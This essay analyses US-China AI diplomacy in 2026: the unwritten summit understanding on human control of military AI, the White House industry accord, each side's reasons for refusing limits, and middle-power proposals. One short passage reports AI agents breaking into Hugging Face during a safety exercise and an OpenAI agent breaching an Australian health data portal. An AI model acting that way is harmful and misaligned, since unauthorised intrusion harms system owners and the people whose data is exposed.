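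### The unwritten understanding on military decisions

On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on something broader than the 2024 statement. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that on the same trip Trump, Xi and Putin issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders could therefore have put the AI understanding in writing too, but they chose not to, which leaves each side free to remember it differently.

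Bessent did not say whether "major" covers a single drone strike, a cyberattack or only the start of a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in the decision but have little influence over it.

Compliance would also be very hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that does not, and an army could change the software setting after an inspector had left. This understanding shows the weakness of Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion to restrict what states do with AI rather than what they possess.

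The United States has not slowed its work on autonomous weapons. On 30 September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). The command may be compatible with what Trump and Xi agreed, as long as a person approves each major operation. Bessent said their understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

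### The White House accord with six companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

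Auditors and controls cost these companies very little compared with what they spend on chips. The accord sets no limit on how powerful a model a company can train or sell. There is still reason to expect some effect on safety, because an auditor might persuade a board to delay a dangerous release, and a company that ignored its auditor could lose customers or face tougher laws.

### Why these steps are not arms control

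*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they contain no "agreed limits and reductions". War on the Rocks points out that they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance between the two, and that they have no means of verification or enforcement.

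The statements on human control are closer to arms control because they concern how a state may use a weapon. The military understanding between the two countries is a statement of intent. A binding version with clear definitions would be arms control, even if it did not limit either side's arsenal. The White House accord is self-regulation because its parties are a government and companies from its own country rather than possible adversaries.

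| Step | Military capability given up | Civilian income given up |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | An option that neither side seemed to want | None |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September 2026 | None | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | None, though reports may expose secrets | None, apart from possible damage to a company's reputation |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Some speed in battle, depending on what counts as "major" | None |
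| White House accord, September 2026 | None | The cost of audits and controls |
| Limits on development, which neither country has accepted | Possibly large | Possibly large |

Measures that require little sacrifice can still prevent accidents. War on the Rocks recounts that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. A telephone call could clear up a mistake like that without either side giving up any computing power. The Cold War hotline served the same purpose. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

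### Washington's reasons for refusing limits

American leaders mostly say that they do not want to fall behind China. In September a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was ahead, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the American lead would threaten national security.

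Trump has also given an economic reason. After the November summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported. AI developers now earn far less than that, so he must have meant the companies' market value or their possible future income.

It is unclear how far Trump's opposition to AI regulation extends. In a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. VOA quoted him as opposing "globalist" regulation. The first wording would rule out strict domestic laws as well as international ones, while the second would leave room for American laws.

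Some American analysts distrust any limit that China might sign. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They compare China with Germany after Versailles and with the Soviet Union. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that states can cheat on agreements they sign. But the risk of cheating justifies refusing every agreement only if good monitoring is impossible or too dangerous to accept.

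The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against enforceable limits. It argues that other countries would use American restraint to catch up, which would harm prosperity and national security. This objection is strongest against a limit that binds only the United States. If the limit also stopped China, the United States would keep its lead. A government would still refuse such a limit if it expected its lead to grow, or thought that the first country to develop much more capable AI would gain a lasting advantage.

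### Beijing's reasons for distrust

Chinese officials speak more favourably of international rules, but they also treat developing AI as their country's right. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes barriers to the technology's supply chain. A Chinese text published by Fudan University compares development and security to "the two wings of a bird" and says that neither can be neglected.

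Beijing's clearest complaint is about American controls on chips. The article *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the two countries' 2024 talks in Geneva, who said Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted those controls. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

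China has been more flexible in practice. Six months after the Geneva meeting, Xi joined Biden's statement on nuclear weapons, although the chip controls were still in place. In November 2026 the United States tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and according to Bessent, Xi still agreed to the understanding on military decisions. China seems willing to make promises that require little of it without first settling the dispute over chips. It might be much less willing to accept a limit on training on those terms, because the chip controls already restrict how much training its companies can do.

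Some people in China also suspect that American companies use safety concerns to control the technology, or that requests for safety data are a way to steal secrets. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators predicted tighter American controls and argued that these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient (Asia Times, 2026).

There is also a military reason for distrust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing would regard any agreement limiting its AI capabilities as arms control, which it associates with the decline of the Soviet Union. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, claim that China strongly prefers arms control for AI. Both could be partly right if China welcomes general principles and rules for others but would refuse a cap that kept it in second place. China is reluctant to accept a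 freeze on nuclear weapons for similar reasons.

American and Chinese expectations make a freeze harder to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. If Washington expects to extend its lead and Beijing expects to close the gap, each will think it has more to gain from continuing than from stopping. Both expectations cannot be right, but each government could refuse a freeze before learning whether its own was wrong.

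### Companies and middle powers

In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

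These companies may have commercial reasons to want a slower pace. If every developer slowed down, they could spend less on training and earn more from each model before it became obsolete. Large companies might also be able to afford testing rules more easily than new competitors. But the leading companies have borrowed and spent heavily expecting better models, so a slowdown could also seriously harm them. Their support may reflect both real fear and self-interest.

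A company's own restraint is better evidence that it will accept limits than its calls for others to show restraint. Rodriguez (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The pause was expensive, but OpenAI then released Astra although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. In 2025 the company had reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. A company can sincerely support a common rule and keep racing until one exists. Rodriguez explains that each company may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first, since customers, investors and researchers could leave for a rival.

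PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries outside the rivalry to use trade to change these incentives. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the European Union would together admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies tested models before release and accepted independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

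The Chemical Weapons Convention used trade in a similar way, by penalising countries that stayed outside it. If the combined market were large enough, an AI company would earn more by accepting the safety tests than by leaving. The plan would do less to restrict military AI, because a government can buy a model for its own forces even if the model's maker cannot sell it in Europe or India. The participating countries would also have to stay united when the United States threatened to retaliate or a company offered one of them a new data centre.

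### What negotiators and voters say

The founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China would not sign an AI treaty as things stand. Jeremie Harris, one of the founders, gave two reasons on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. The US Senate would have to ratify a treaty, and nobody has the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped.

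Experienced negotiators know which demands usually make talks fail. But interviews with leading figures are not a random sample, and most arms control negotiators gained their experience with weapons that have few civilian buyers. They may be better judges of verification than of what an industry would give up. The Senate is also less of an obstacle than Harris suggests, since a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of senators but some international agreements do not. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, though this also made it easier for the next president to leave.

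Harris and his brother Edouard think an AI disaster that killed many people could bring Trump and Xi to negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations offers a precedent, saying that American–Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the hotline and the partial test ban followed within a year. This overlooks the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent, but the crisis probably did make both governments more willing to compromise. The agreements that followed were still modest, and the two countries kept enlarging their arsenals.

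Voters seem more worried about the pace of AI than their governments are. In an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The centre usually surveys just over a thousand adults from a panel recruited at random from American households, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the majority is very unlikely to be due to chance.

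The poll does not show how much those people would pay for a slower pace. If a limit cut annual economic growth from 2.5 to 2 per cent and household income grew with the economy, a household earning $80,000 a year would be about $400 worse off after one year and about $4,900 a year worse off after ten. A survey could state this cost and ask half the respondents to assume that China would also slow down and the other half to assume that it would not. The answers would show how much support depends on the cost and how much on China's choice, although people often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually would.

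People may also mean different things by "too fast". Rodriguez notes that many imagine a slowdown would mean switching off ChatGPT, though it could leave existing models in use. Others may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or children. Many American communities have gone further than answering a poll and tried to block new data centres, at the risk of losing tax revenue and construction work. Their complaints are largely about farmland, water and electricity, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they would view a treaty on dangerous AI.

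### Testing whether income or security is the obstacle

Governments have so far accepted steps on AI that require them to give up almost nothing and refused those that might require them to give up a lot. Leaders may refuse limits because they want the income from AI, or because they fear that a rival would become stronger. A limit on development would threaten both income and security, so the refusals alone do not show which matters more.

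When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, without suggesting that China would too, he talked about beating China. He mentioned trillions of dollars when he described rules that both countries might adopt. Income may therefore matter more to him once a limit also binds China. But these were brief remarks to reporters, and he may not have had the distinction between one-sided and shared limits in mind.

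The United States accepted some lost sales when it imposed chip controls to keep advanced hardware from China. This shows that security can outweigh a modest amount of income, but not that it would outweigh trillions of dollars.

Other observations would separate the two explanations more clearly.

| Observation | Expected if income is the main obstacle | Expected if security is the main obstacle |
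|---|---|---|
| Negotiators propose a binding limit on AI with no civilian use | Governments accept it | Governments refuse unless they can verify it safely |
| Engineers can verify a mutual limit on training without exposing secrets | Governments still refuse | Governments become more willing |
| The value of AI companies collapses while the rivalry continues | Resistance weakens | Resistance stays about the same |
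| A country has a large AI business but takes little part in the rivalry | It resists limits | It is open to them |

The first test has begun on a small scale with autonomous weapons. Limiting them need not reduce civilian income, yet Washington and Beijing have reached only an unwritten understanding with an undefined exception. This is evidence that security concerns can block a limit even when commercial interests don't oppose it. Income may still matter for civilian AI, where far more money is at stake.

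The second and third tests may never be as distinct as they appear in the table, because a leader who refuses a limit to protect economic growth may want that growth to pay for military strength. If the same leader would still refuse even if another country made up the lost income, money alone is unlikely to be the obstacle.

South Korea could provide evidence for the fourth test. Its companies earn a great deal from memory chips for AI data centres, but it is not competing with the United States and China for military leadership in AI. If it joined the proposed group of middle powers and supported rules that reduced those sales, that would count against the income explanation. If it refused, the reason could be lost sales or pressure from the United States, on which South Korea depends for its defence.
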